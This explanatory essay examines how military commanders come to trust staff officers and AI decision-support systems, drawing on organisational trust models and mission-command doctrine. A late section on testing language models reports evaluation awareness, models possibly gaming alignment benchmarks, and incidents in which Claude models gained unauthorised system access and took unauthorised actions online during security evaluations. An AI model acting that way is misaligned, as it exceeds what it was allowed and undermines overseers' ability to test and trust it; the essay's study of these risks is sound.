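# Trust between humans and machines in military decision-making

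## What it means for a commander to trust a person or a machine

Military commanders seldom see the target, the supply route or the enemy column for themselves, so they depend mostly on information and advice from staff officers, subordinate commanders and, increasingly, software that sorts sensor data, picks out objects and recommends what to do about them. Psychologists and management scholars have studied this kind of dependence between people since the 1950s. Automation researchers later applied their ideas to machines, and military writers have drawn on both bodies of work. Researchers who study trust in military decision-making examine what makes a commander willing to act on advice from a person or a machine, and when that willingness is justified.

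In a hypothetical case, a brigade commander has a report of an enemy command post in a two-storey building. An intelligence officer on the staff recommends striking it, and so does a decision-support system, which is software that informs or recommends a military decision without carrying it out. Both recommend the same weapon and timing. The commander has the authority to approve or reject the strike, but has ten minutes to decide and no way to see inside the building.

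In the vocabulary of the field the commander is the trustor, the one who trusts, and the officer and the system are both trustees. The commander is vulnerable, because something of value is at stake: if the building turns out to house families, people die and the commander has to answer for it. Risk is the prospect of that loss, meaning how likely it is and how bad it would be. (It is tempting to treat the two matching recommendations as double confirmation. They are that only if the officer reached the conclusion without looking at the system's output first.)

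### Trust and the words around it

Much of the field starts from a definition in a management paper, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trustor, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) checked seven well-known definitions for five features: trust is an expectation, it is about a specific party, it concerns future actions, it anticipates good outcomes for the trustor, and it involves risk. Only the 1995 definition and one that John Lee and Katrina See wrote for automation in 2004 had all five. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals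 when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

Trustworthiness is the set of properties in a trustee that would justify trust. A system can have these properties even if everyone in the headquarters ignores it. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a commentary for the US Army War College, also distinguishes trust, a psychological disposition, from trustworthiness, which depends on the trustee's properties.

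Reliance is a behaviour, and a commander can easily rely on a system without trusting it, by ordering the strike on its recommendation despite private doubts. *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019) points out that people may use an AI service they do not fully trust if they feel they have no alternative. A commander with ten minutes to decide and no drone overhead is in roughly that position.

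Confidence is harder to separate from trust, and many writers don't distinguish the two. Mayer and colleagues take their distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. A person who leaves home every morning without ever thinking of carrying a weapon is confident, while a person who chooses between options knowing that someone else may let them down is trusting. By that test, a commander who approves the system's recommendations out of habit, without considering that it could be wrong, is confident in it but doesn't trust it. Defence researchers use the words more loosely. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes trust in a human-machine team as the human's confidence in the reliability of the system's conclusions and in its ability to accomplish defined tasks.

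Control reduces the need for trust. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any double-dealing. The employee then risks little, so his cooperation isn't evidence of trust. Control also makes it harder to judge whether someone is trustworthy. A subordinate may behave perfectly under close supervision, but the supervisor can't tell whether he would do so without it. Perry's *Trust but Verify*, an Air University paper on large language models, lists control alongside character and competence as things to weigh in deciding whether to trust a model. Under the 1995 definition, however, control is a way of managing without trust rather than a reason for it.

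Predictability is not a substitute for trust either. Mayer and colleagues observe that nobody brings bad news to a boss who always "shoots the messenger," precisely because his reaction is predictable. Similarly, a targeting system that misses every camouflaged vehicle is predictable but unhelpful.

### The 1995 model, step by step

The model begins with what the trustor believes about the trustee. Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier lists of such beliefs, some with as many as ten items, and reduced them to ability, benevolence and integrity. All three are perceptions, so the model describes how much trust results even when the commander's beliefs are badly wrong.

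Ability is the skill and competence that lets someone be effective in a particular domain. An intelligence officer who is excellent at reading imagery may know little about how the enemy moves its headquarters, but the commander needs an answer that draws on both.

Benevolence is the extent to which the trustee wants to do good to the trustor for reasons other than selfish gain. The example in the original paper is a mentor who helps a protégé without being required to or rewarded for it. For the brigade commander, the officer's benevolence depends on whether the officer wants the brigade to succeed or wants credit for finding the command post.

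Integrity means that the trustee holds to a set of principles that the trustor finds acceptable. Someone who always pursues profit at all costs is sticking to a principle, but most trustors will not see that person as having integrity.

These beliefs can vary independently, and a shortfall in any of them may be enough to undermine trust. A mentor with excellent judgement and a spotless reputation may still not care about the protégé, who would then be unwise to confess a mistake. A kind mentor who doesn't know how the company works can do real damage. The paper leaves open how weak one belief can be while the others still sustain trust. It describes a manager who treats most people badly but repeatedly goes out of the way for one employee. Perhaps that employee should trust the manager, since the goodwill looks real, but she may also wonder when the manager will start treating her badly too.

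The answer depends partly on the employee's propensity to trust, a general readiness to trust others that is assumed to be stable. Before the trustor knows anything about the trustee, trust depends on propensity alone. Later, propensity strengthens or weakens the effect of the three beliefs. McGrath and colleagues cite a 2007 meta-analysis by Jason Colquitt and others, which found that propensity and perceived trustworthiness are correlated but that each has its own effect on trust. This is decent support for treating them as separate factors.

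The relative importance of integrity and benevolence also changes over time. Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because people can learn about a newcomer's integrity from reputation and third parties, but can judge the newcomer's benevolence towards them only through direct dealings. On this account, a commander's trust in a staff officer who arrived last week rests mainly on the officer's reputation for honesty.

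Trust carries no risk until the trustor acts on it. Before acting, the trustor compares the level of trust, *T*, with the perceived risk of the situation, *R*, which leaves out everything to do with the particular trustee. The commander acts on the advice when *T* > *R* and holds back when *R* > *T*. The model has no common scale for the two, so it describes the decision but can't be used to calculate it. Suppose the same officer recommends striking a lone truck on an empty road in the morning and the two-storey building in the afternoon, and the commander approves the first strike but refuses the second. The commander's trust in the officer may not have changed, because the rise in *R* is enough to explain the refusal. Counting how often people follow advice therefore measures a mix of *T* and *R* rather than trust alone.

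Mayer and colleagues saw this problem and asked researchers to measure the beliefs, the trust and the risky act separately. They expected trust itself to be the hardest to measure, because being willing to be vulnerable is only subtly different from being vulnerable, and they thought it would require surveys. They treat monitoring as a sign that the trustor is *not* taking a risk. A commander who sends a drone to check every building before approving a strike is following advice without depending on it much.

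The outcome then affects how much the commander trusts the officer next time. The commander thinks better of the officer if the strike hits a command post, and worse if it hits a family home. In the model this effect is indirect: the outcome changes the commander's beliefs about the officer's ability, benevolence and integrity, and those beliefs set the level of trust. Earlier researchers had suggested a direct effect. The indirect route demands more of the trustor, who has to decide what the outcome was evidence of. After a bad strike, the officer may have misread the imagery (a failure of ability), kept quiet about doubts to please the commander (integrity), or been chasing a promotion (benevolence). More training will fix only the misread imagery. Context can also clear the trustee altogether. Employees who doubt a manager's integrity after an inconsistent decision stop doubting it once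 they learn that the order came from above.

This account of trust concerns people in organisations, and its definition covers only a party whom the trustor perceives as acting "with volition". By that definition, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it, and it is unclear whether a commander can trust a decision-support system. McGrath and colleagues describe how Lee and See addressed this problem by translating the three beliefs into terms that apply to machines. Ability became performance, which is how reliable and accurate the system is and has been. Integrity became process, which is how well the system's way of working suits the situation and the operator's goals. Benevolence became purpose, which is what the designer intended the system for, and this avoids the question of whether a machine can have intent of its own.

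### Four variables in place of three

A version for military use has four trustee variables: integrity, intent, ability and results. Three of them map easily onto the 1995 model.

| Four-variable scheme | 1995 model | Lee and See, for machines | Covey's "cores" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Integrity | Process | Integrity |
| Intent | Benevolence | Purpose | Intent |
| Ability | Ability | Performance | Capabilities |
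| Results | No separate belief; outcomes update the other beliefs | Performance, which includes past reliability | Results |

Intent is slightly broader than benevolence. Mayer and colleagues considered the words "intentions" and "motives" but rejected them because they cover more than the trustee's attitude to the trustor. The broader term is useful in a headquarters because a commander cares what an officer wants for the mission as well as for the commander.

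The four-variable scheme's real addition to the 1995 model is results, the trustee's record of past performance. In the 1995 model, a good outcome affects trust only by changing what the trustor believes about the trustee, whereas in the four-variable scheme the trustor also judges the record directly. This suits machines, since a commander who has no idea how the software works can still ask how often it has been right. But a good record will usually raise the commander's opinion of ability as well, so the same twenty successful strikes can count twice. A bare record also doesn't show why things went well, a question the trustor at least has to ask in the 1995 model's feedback loop.

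The organisational scholars Graham Dietz and Deanne Den Hartog similarly add predictability to the 1995 factors, and Toreini and colleagues adopt that four-part list for AI. Predictability differs slightly from results because it concerns whether the trustee behaves consistently, not whether the behaviour worked.

The four names also resemble those in *The Speed of Trust*, a 2006 business book by Stephen M. R. Covey, which lists four "cores" of credibility: integrity, intent, capabilities and results. *Building a Winning Culture* (2020), from Covey's company FranklinCovey, compares them to a tree. Intent, meaning a person's motive and agenda, is the trunk, half above ground and half below, and results are the fruit. FranklinCovey's *The 4 Cores of Credibility* groups integrity and intent as character, and capabilities and results as competence. "Results" again means a track record, which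 people judge partly on past performance, according to Vistage's *Speed of Trust (Part 1) w/ Stephen M.R. Covey*.

The military scheme may have come from Covey, whom soldiers have certainly read. *A Good Tool for Leadership and Leader-Building Tool Kit*, written for an Army readership in The Griffon, links his four cores to the Army Ethic and the Army Values. *The Emotional Constructs of Trust* (2016), by Kamena and Potter, both then at the US Air War College, recommends Covey's thirteen behaviours for leaders and also cites ability, integrity and benevolence as the attributes of trustworthiness. Both traditions were therefore in circulation among military teachers, which makes a borrowing plausible. It remains a guess, because although "intent" and "results" are Covey's words, "ability" is the word from the 1995 paper, and someone who started from that paper and wanted a heading for past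 performance could have ended up with nearly the same list.

Covey also wrote his cores as advice for people who want others to trust them, whereas the 1995 model describes someone deciding whether to trust. A list that works for self-improvement may or may not work for assessing software.

Better evidence for the split between character and competence comes from studies by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman of how ordinary people use trust-related words, which Wood (2026) draws on in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*. The words fell into four groups, which form two broader kinds of trust. Performance trust covers reliable and capable, and moral trust covers sincere and ethical. People tend to ask about performance when the trustee is a machine, but Wood thinks that in war they should often ask about more. A targeting system could find enemy vehicles and guide weapons onto them every time without ever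 taking account of civilians nearby. It would score well on ability and results, and a commander who asked only whether it was reliable would not learn that it ignored civilians. A second system might strike less often because its designers built in safeguards against civilian deaths. Wood considers it a badly formed question to ask which of the two is more trustworthy on a single scale.

Some defence writing defines trust in machines by performance alone. *Trust in AI*, from the London defence institute RUSI, defines trust in AI as humans having certain expectations of how it will behave, without reference to intentionality or morality on its part. This definition is defensible for machines, but it means that a commander's "trust" in a machine covers less than the same commander's trust in an officer.

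### Mission command and mutual trust

Armed forces cared about trust before AI because mission command depends on it. In this style of command, the superior states the purpose and subordinates choose how to achieve it. Colonel William Ostlund, in an essay of about 2018 for the Modern War Institute at West Point, lists the six principles in ADP 6-0, the US Army manual of the day. Commanders should build teams that hold together because their members trust one another, make sure everyone understands the situation in the same way, and state their intent clearly. They should also give mission orders, which set the goal and leave the method open, and take prudent risks. Subordinates should use their initiative, but with discipline. The 2019 edition added competence, making ability an explicit part of the doctrine.

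Mission command depends on trust because a company commander cannot supervise platoons that are out of radio contact. Mayer and colleagues made the same observation about self-directed teams in American firms, where trust has to replace supervision once managers can no longer watch the work. The British Army also has mission command as its philosophy, yet The Army Leader notes that a company commander will still trust some platoon commanders more than others, and that the amount of trust often varies with the task and the conditions. This is close to what the academic model would predict.

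The manual that Ostlund quotes defines mutual trust as "shared confidence among commanders, subordinates, and partners", and adds that people gain or lose it more through everyday actions than through grand gestures. Luhmann would have objected to "confidence", which he distinguished from trust. The word "mutual" is a bigger problem, because the 1995 model covers only one trustor's trust in one trustee, a limit the paper acknowledges. Describing mutual trust means applying the model twice, once to the commander's trust that the platoon leader will stay within the intent of the order, and once to the platoon leader's trust that the commander will stand by a reasonable decision that goes wrong.

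Ostlund complains that the downward half of this relationship often fails. He compares some senior officers to turtles that bask in mission command while all is well and dive off the log at the first disturbance. He says battalion and brigade commanders have had to guess at their superiors' intent and then found no support when things went badly. This is one officer's testimony, but he had commanded a battalion and a counterterrorism task force. If the subordinate is a program, it is hard to say what the downward half would consist of, which leaves open whether mission command can include machines.

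### Three kinds of military AI

How much a commander risks by trusting a machine depends on what the machine does. In *Trusting machine intelligence* (2023), Michael Mayer of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), who is not the Mayer of the 1995 model, sorts military AI into three kinds. He admits that the boundaries between them are not clear-cut.

Data integration and analysis is the least visible use of AI. Algorithms choose radio frequencies, process sensor data aboard a drone before transmission, look for targets in imagery, and flag odd behaviour on a computer network. Operators may not notice that AI is involved, even though it shapes what they see. In Luhmann's terms, many of them have confidence in it but have never had occasion to trust it.

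Autonomous systems act in the physical world or in networks with some independence. Mayer includes existing air and missile defences and loitering munitions (weapons that circle an area until a target appears), along with the "loyal wingman" aircraft that several air forces want to fly beside piloted jets. The more autonomous a system is, the more it resembles a team member exercising something like judgement, and the more its human partners need to know about what it will try to do.

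Decision-support systems advise commanders, who already use them to estimate collateral damage and compute firing solutions for air defence. More ambitious schemes would have AI generate whole courses of action. In Mosaic Warfare, a concept from the Pentagon research agency DARPA, human commanders choose tasks from machine-generated options, and machines coordinate the scattered forces that carry them out.

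Mayer argues that the consequences of misplaced trust grow from data analysis through autonomous systems to decision support. He ranks decision support above weapons that can fire by themselves because errors accumulate from one layer to the next. A system that advises a headquarters uses the output of data analysis and may direct groups of autonomous platforms, so it inherits their errors and adds its own. Before software recommended striking the two-storey building, for example, other software had probably labelled an antenna on the roof. A mistake at the headquarters level can also affect the whole operation or escalate the conflict.

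The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) shows where decision support stands in 2026. The Army announced a prototype award for it in July 2025. Pfaff describes it as joining previously separate systems and using AI to analyse their data quickly, to give a headquarters one continuously updated picture of the battlefield. He expects such systems to go on to propose decisions, and perhaps to make them, while staff officers spend less time assembling the picture and more time interpreting it. He also thinks the grounds for trust will change as this happens. A human can in principle check whether the object in an image is an enemy vehicle, but nobody can check a forecast of enemy intent in advance. Even the outcome may not show whether the forecast was sound, since "a failed plan may still be the best one available under the circumstances". A commander can eventually verify a claim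 that a building contains a command post, but a claim that destroying it will make the enemy pull back is much harder to judge, whether it comes from an officer or a machine.

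## Integrity and intent in people and machines

When a commander cannot check a piece of advice, much depends on the character of whoever gave it. The brigade commander can hardly test the intelligence officer's forecast that the enemy will pull back, but can still consider the officer's integrity, meaning whether the officer tells the truth when it is unwelcome, and the officer's intent, meaning what the officer hopes to gain from the strike.

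### What a commander can learn about an officer

In their 1995 model, Mayer and colleagues list four things people use to judge integrity: whether the person's past actions are consistent, what credible third parties report, whether the person has a strong sense of justice, and whether deeds match words. A headquarters supplies evidence on all four, since former commanders write reports and answer the telephone, and the staff meets every morning. Most of this evidence comes from behavior that carries little risk for the officer, though. An officer has good career reasons to be candid about small matters in front of the brigade commander. Honesty is stronger evidence of integrity when it goes against the officer's own interests. If the officer who recommended the strike volunteers that the newest image of the building is two days old, both the recommendation and the officer look weaker, so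 a person without scruples would have little reason to mention it.

Intent is harder to judge, because most conduct fits more than one motive. An officer who wants to protect the brigade and an officer who wants credit for finding the command post will both recommend the strike. They behave differently only when the officer's interests conflict with the brigade's. Suppose a second source suggests that the command post moved last night. The officer must then choose between reporting this and keeping the credit. Such conflicts are rare, which is one reason intent takes longer to judge than integrity.

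It is useful to judge integrity and intent separately because problems with each call for different precautions. When an ambitious officer never distorts the facts, the commander can accept them and discount the officer's enthusiasm. A devoted officer who softens bad news to spare the commander means well, but somebody should check the facts behind the recommendation.

Officers also know that their superiors are assessing them, and some behave better as a result. Commanders can partly compensate for this because they have been staff officers themselves. They know the temptations, can often recognise evasiveness, and can assume that the officer fears disgrace or a court martial, but none of this helps them with software.

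### Whether a machine has motives to judge

A conventional program that computes firing solutions follows steps that its programmers spelled out, so a question about its intent is a question about theirs. This connection is weaker for machine learning systems. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) points out that such systems learn how to decide from training data rather than from explicit instructions, which makes unanticipated behaviour more likely. Lee and See had replaced benevolence with the designer's intended purpose, but what a trained system has learned to do can differ from that purpose. AI researchers call this misalignment when the system ends up pursuing something its developers did not want.

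One response is to leave motive out of the definition of trust. In the RUSI paper, produced with the defence contractor QinetiQ, Christina Balis and Paul O'Neill acknowledge that traditional definitions of trust require a belief in the trustee's goodwill as well as its competence, and that some scholars reject the word "trust" for machines because today's systems have no intentions. They keep the word but define it by expected behaviour alone. This definition matches how soldiers talk, and it is practical because researchers can measure expectations. The Pentagon agency DARPA was already looking for ways to measure pilots' trust in AI during dogfights.

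If trust requires only positive expectations, it is hard to distinguish from reliance on any familiar object, such as a driver's reliance on a bridge. Balis and O'Neill reduce this problem by asking commanders to consider the purpose for which people use the AI, which brings intent back into their account, though as the intent of people rather than of the machine. They also insist that performance and reliability alone cannot secure trust, and their five "trust points" extend to the organisation around the system.

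In a 2018 essay for the United Nations University, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that no one should trust AI at all. *A Relational Approach to Trust-Building*, a paper by Barrett-Taylor and Byrne for NATO's science organisation, reports Bryson's reason from the work of the philosopher Margit Sutrop: trust is a relationship between peers, and a machine is not a peer. People can engineer AI so that its failures are traceable, and can then hold the humans responsible to account. On this view, the commander should trust or distrust the institutions that built the system.

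This rests on the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between trust and reliance. When a person we trust fails us, we may feel betrayed, but an object we merely rely on can only disappoint us. Duenser and Douglas add a political reason for Bryson's caution. If a system causes a death, its developers are ethically responsible, but attributing intentions to the system can let them escape that responsibility.

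Bryson's position gives better guidance on who should answer for a failure than on what to do beforehand. Knowing that an inquiry could later question the supplier does not help a commander who has ten minutes to decide whether to strike the two-storey building. The inquiry may well question the commander instead, who approved the strike. Accountability also works best when the people behind a system could have foreseen the failure, which is sometimes not possible with a trained system.

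Mission command adds a difficulty that neither position removes, because it requires trust in both directions. Balis and O'Neill treat trust between humans and current AI as one-way. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, likewise holds that the principle of mutual trust does not apply to machines, and that the commander instead develops confidence in them. In its vignette, the commander sets the intent and the bounds, then lets a machine take on the risk of saving a soldier's life so that human teammates can continue their main tasks. This kind of delegation works quite well without mutual trust, because the machine does not need assurance that the commander will stand by it afterwards.

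Heather Roff and David Danks argue that, at least for some weapons, trust requires more than expectations of behaviour. Their 2018 article in the *Journal of Military Ethics* distinguishes trust based on predictability from interpersonal trust, which involves understanding the trustee's values, beliefs and dispositions. According to *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training card for project teams in the UK Ministry of Defence, their argument depends on the type of autonomy. A system with predictable autonomy follows fixed rules in a well-defined environment, so its operator can learn how it behaves and expect the same again. A system with adaptive autonomy changes its behaviour as conditions change, which makes its record a poorer guide to its next action, and war constantly produces new conditions. The operator therefore needs some understanding of what the system tends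 to favour in new situations, which for a human colleague would mean knowing their values.

Roff and Danks thought armed forces bought weapons, trained people to use them and fielded them in ways that gave operators no such understanding. They proposed training that covers how the system makes decisions, more transparent design, and continuous evaluation. The card links these proposals to JSP 936, the UK's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, which requires suitably qualified staff, transparency and assessment throughout a system's life.

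A sceptic could reply that all three proposals would only help operators predict the system better, and that talk of values adds nothing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance suggests a way to settle this. He observed that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is often to treat it as if it wanted to win and knew the rules, whatever is going on inside. On this reading, Roff and Danks can argue that operators will anticipate an adaptive weapon better by knowing its dispositions than by memorising its past outputs, without claiming that the weapon cares about anything. Balis and O'Neill could accept that without changing their definition, but they would then have to explain how anyone forms sound expectations about untested situations.

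### The system that strikes reliably

Malle and Ullman's measure lets us discuss the moral side of a machine without first deciding whether it has a mind. Wood gives the example of a targeting system that deserves performance trust but not moral trust. The example has no figures, but invented ones would make the mechanism easier to see.

Suppose two systems each receive the same twenty enemy vehicles as targets. Civilians are close to five of them. In four of those cases, the expected civilian deaths would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, so the legal principle of proportionality forbids the strike. In the fifth case, a strike would be lawful. System A ignores civilians and hits all twenty. System B holds fire whenever it detects civilians nearby, so it hits fifteen.

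| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles hit | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Unlawful strikes | 4 | 0 |
| Lawful targets left alone | 0 | 1 |
| Correct decisions, counting restraint | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

A commander who looks only at the first row will prefer System A, and will have measured its reliability accurately. The last row reverses the ranking because it changes the task from hitting vehicles to deciding properly whether to hit them. (A system that hit fifteen vehicles because it failed to recognise the other five would have the same strike rate as System B and none of the merit. The commander therefore has to know *why* a system held fire.)

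This partly supports Balis and O'Neill. If the commander writes restraint into the expected behaviour, the ethical difference becomes a difference in performance, which any competent test will detect. This is true for much of what matters in targeting, and it is a good reason to score tests on more than hits. But the last row counts an unlawful strike and a missed vehicle as one error each, and few people would weigh them equally. Whoever chooses the score has to decide how to weigh a strike on a family against a missed vehicle, which is already part of the moral decision.

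Sincerity, the other half of moral trust, is harder to score. Wood suggests that built-in safeguards may show that the people who deploy a system sincerely respect the laws of war. But a contractor who added the same safeguard only to pass the acceptance test would get the same score as a sincere one. The difference might show later, when a unit complains that the safeguard makes it miss targets and the contractor has to decide whether to loosen it.

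Wood also argues that whether people trust a system depends partly on the mission. An army unit fighting another army may find a highly lethal drone trustworthy because it kills enemies dependably, while peacekeepers may find the same drone deeply untrustworthy because it is unlikely to help with their mission. The four trustee variables can account for this difference, since integrity depends on principles that the trustor accepts. But certifying a system as trustworthy for one mission therefore provides little evidence that it will be trustworthy for the next. Wood's remedy, that soldiers should act as handlers of such systems rather than users, concerns how commanders should employ them.

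### The developer as a second trustee

In Wood's example the sincerity belongs to people, and several other sources also treat people as part of what the user trusts. Balis and O'Neill expect that in mature applications the trustee will usually be both the AI system and its provider. Duenser and Douglas call this the "duality of trust", in which the user relies on the technology and trusts its supplier. The commander must therefore judge two trustees, and integrity and intent apply literally to the provider because it is a human organisation. Judging its integrity includes asking whether it discloses failures that could lose it a contract, and judging its intent includes asking whether it wants the mission to succeed or just wants the next order.

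Trust in a machine does not automatically carry over to the people who make it, or vice versa. Duenser and Douglas describe people who distrust a company because its values differ from theirs, but who have good reasons to trust one of its products or who trust the regulations that govern the company.

Barrett-Taylor and Byrne use a parachute to explain how trust passes from people to an object. Parachutists rely on a parachute because they trust that the people who made, maintained and packed it did their jobs properly. Parachute packers in several armies pledge to be ready to jump with any parachute they have certified, which ties their own safety to the quality of their work.

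A machine that packs parachutes cannot make such a pledge. According to a story from France, the supervisor of one such machine took a parachute at random from those it had packed and jumped with it. Macé (2003) wrote about a French automated parachute-maintenance unit in *Le maintien en condition des parachutes*, but it is uncertain whether the jump took place there.

The jump was a poor test of the machine. If one parachute in a hundred had been badly packed, the supervisor would still have had a 99 per cent chance of picking a good one. The jump was much better evidence about the supervisor, because only someone who believed in the machine would be likely to take that risk, and the random choice ruled out the suspicion that a colleague had prepared a special parachute. It also put the supervisor in the same position as the soldiers. They could then extend their trust in a person who knew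 the machine to the machine, but only as far as the supervisor's knowledge of it was sound, since a sincere supervisor who had overlooked a rare fault would have jumped just as willingly.

Makers of targeting software have no obvious equivalent. Their engineers do not sit in the two-storey building, and seldom sit in the brigade headquarters. They can explain the software's output, but users have to trust the explanation too. Balis and O'Neill observe that an explanation is only a story about a decision, and that even a compelling story may be false. Duenser and Douglas note that users have to trust the developer to provide an explanation that matches what the system does. They examined 172 papers that discussed trust in connection with AI ethics principles, 108 of them under transparency and explainability. Many assumed that transparency builds trust, but the experimental evidence was mixed,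 and in some cases transparency reduced trust.

Barrett-Taylor and Byrne cite the philosopher Karoline Reinhardt's argument that transparency lessens the need for trust because it removes uncertainty. Someone who could see exactly how a system worked would have less need to take the developer's word. No commander can see this in a large machine-learning system, and to a surprising extent neither can the developer. An honest company can therefore share everything it knows about its product and still be wrong about what the product will do.

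### What testing can show about a language model

This problem is sharpest with large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can advise on almost anything a staff might ask about. Perry includes character among the things to weigh before trusting such a model. Measuring a model's character means finding out what it tends to do across many situations, including those in which bad behaviour would go unnoticed.

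Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has tried to make such an assessment of its own products. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's much longer *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, found the risk from its models as of July 2026 to be low.

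The 2026 assessment separates misalignment that Anthropic knows about from misalignment it may have missed. It also separates pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, from misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Anthropic considers undetected severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". It judges that its experience with earlier models and its direct assessment of the current models' behaviour each make this unlikely, and that its experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes and its examination of how it trained the current models each make it somewhat unlikely. Similarly, a commander might judge a new officer by earlier graduates of the same academy, the officer's conduct at work, experiments with deliberately bad training, and the officer's own schooling.

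The overall verdict is stronger than any of its four grounds, which is reasonable if the grounds can fail independently. If two tests each miss a misaligned model one time in five, both will miss it one time in twenty-five if their failures are independent, but one time in five if the same thing causes both to fail. An obvious candidate for a common cause is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves accordingly, as an officer does on the day of an inspection. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. It could distort both the record of earlier models and the assessment of current ones.

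The AI researcher Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that although companies report how their models do on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. In her view, there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, examined Anthropic's argument in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives the reviewers' best guess that the company was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' still limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently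 ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

In terms of the four trustee variables, METR found the models fairly safe because their ability was limited, and left the question of intent open. This is a problem for anyone who wants a capable adviser. A commander looks for an officer with great ability and good intent, and would take little comfort from learning that an officer of doubtful loyalty was not yet able to do much harm. This kind of reassurance also weakens as the models improve.

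The review was itself limited, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review. Anthropic thus allowed a reviewer to publish an unflattering verdict on its work, which as evidence about the developer resembles the officer volunteering that the image is two days old. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There may be good security reasons for withholding such examples, but a reader who saw only the public version would still have formed too favourable a view.

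METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the risk from models that automate AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That threshold concerns what the models can do, so the finding does not change the first review's assessment of their dispositions.

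Testing reveals some dispositions. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. A mistake in an outside firm's test environment had let them reach the internet. In August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the internet, which the institute had deliberately let it access. In all these cases the testers had deliberately switched off the models' usual cyber safeguards. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". It had described both faults in documents published with earlier models.

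The second fault closely resembles that of Wood's targeting system, which pursues its task without taking account of what else it damages. Anthropic's earlier tests had detected the fault, so they were measuring something real. But knowing about the disposition did not prevent the incidents, and no one could have predicted from the tests where it would next appear.

An alarming test result does not necessarily prove bad intent. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) calls for clearer definitions of what such studies look for, more varied data, sounder experiments, and evidence about the internal causes of a model's behaviour. A model that deceives in a contrived scenario may be following a cue in the text, and one that behaves well may be responding to signs that it is being tested. Without knowing the cause, researchers cannot say which behaviour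 will carry over to use in a military headquarters.

For a military user the gap is wider than METR's verdict suggests, because the review concerns catastrophic harm. A model could quietly favour whichever course of action its user seemed to prefer, and so help to kill the families in the two-storey building, yet fall far short of a catastrophe in that sense. Anthropic's argument about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts probably matters most to a commander. The company claims that the expected harm is low, not that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and it concedes that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. A civilian developer will have had little chance to test a context such as a brigade headquarters under fire, where staff have ten minutes to decide and an enemy is feeding them false information.

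## Ability, results and what a track record can show

A commander who cannot determine what a system is disposed to do can still ask how good it is at the job and how well it has done so far. In the four-variable scheme, these are ability and results. Results have already happened, but the commander has to infer ability from tests, training and some idea of how the trustee works. The brigade's intelligence officer may be very good at reading rooftop antennas but never have done it in action. Or the officer may have found six command posts in the last campaign, when the enemy made them easy to find by parking its staff cars outside.

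Evidence of ability can mislead because a demonstration covers only the conditions somebody thought to set up. The Pentagon rates new equipment by technology readiness levels, from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (proven in operations). Browne and Bailey (2025) point out in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that an AI model can reach level 7 (a prototype working in an operational environment) and still fail when its inputs fall outside its training data.

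A US Air Force experiment in September 2025, called DASH 3, produced striking evidence of AI tools' ability but no evidence of their results in use. Military staff from three countries and several AI tools worked on planning problems such as rerouting aircraft whose base had come under attack. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the humans typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48 per cent of these were viable and tactically valid. The tools took less than a minute, and the best of them scored 97 per cent. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the problems were deliberately outside the participants' normal training, that the data were unclassified substitutes for real data, and that the company behind the winning tool had reworked the whole briefing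 package so that its software could process it. The 97 per cent probably also overstates the winning tool's ability slightly, because that tool was picked as the best of several after the scores were in. Nobody flew the plans, so the 97 per cent is only the share of the tool's plans that Air Force evaluators thought would work.

Results can mislead when nobody knows what produced them. In *Fighting with Data*, the monograph behind his commentary on fit, Pfaff (2026) retells the case of an image classifier that was very good at telling huskies from wolves. Researchers found that it was responding to snow in the background. Its good record came from an ability to recognise snow, and would not have lasted once it was given pictures without any.

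### How much a clean record proves

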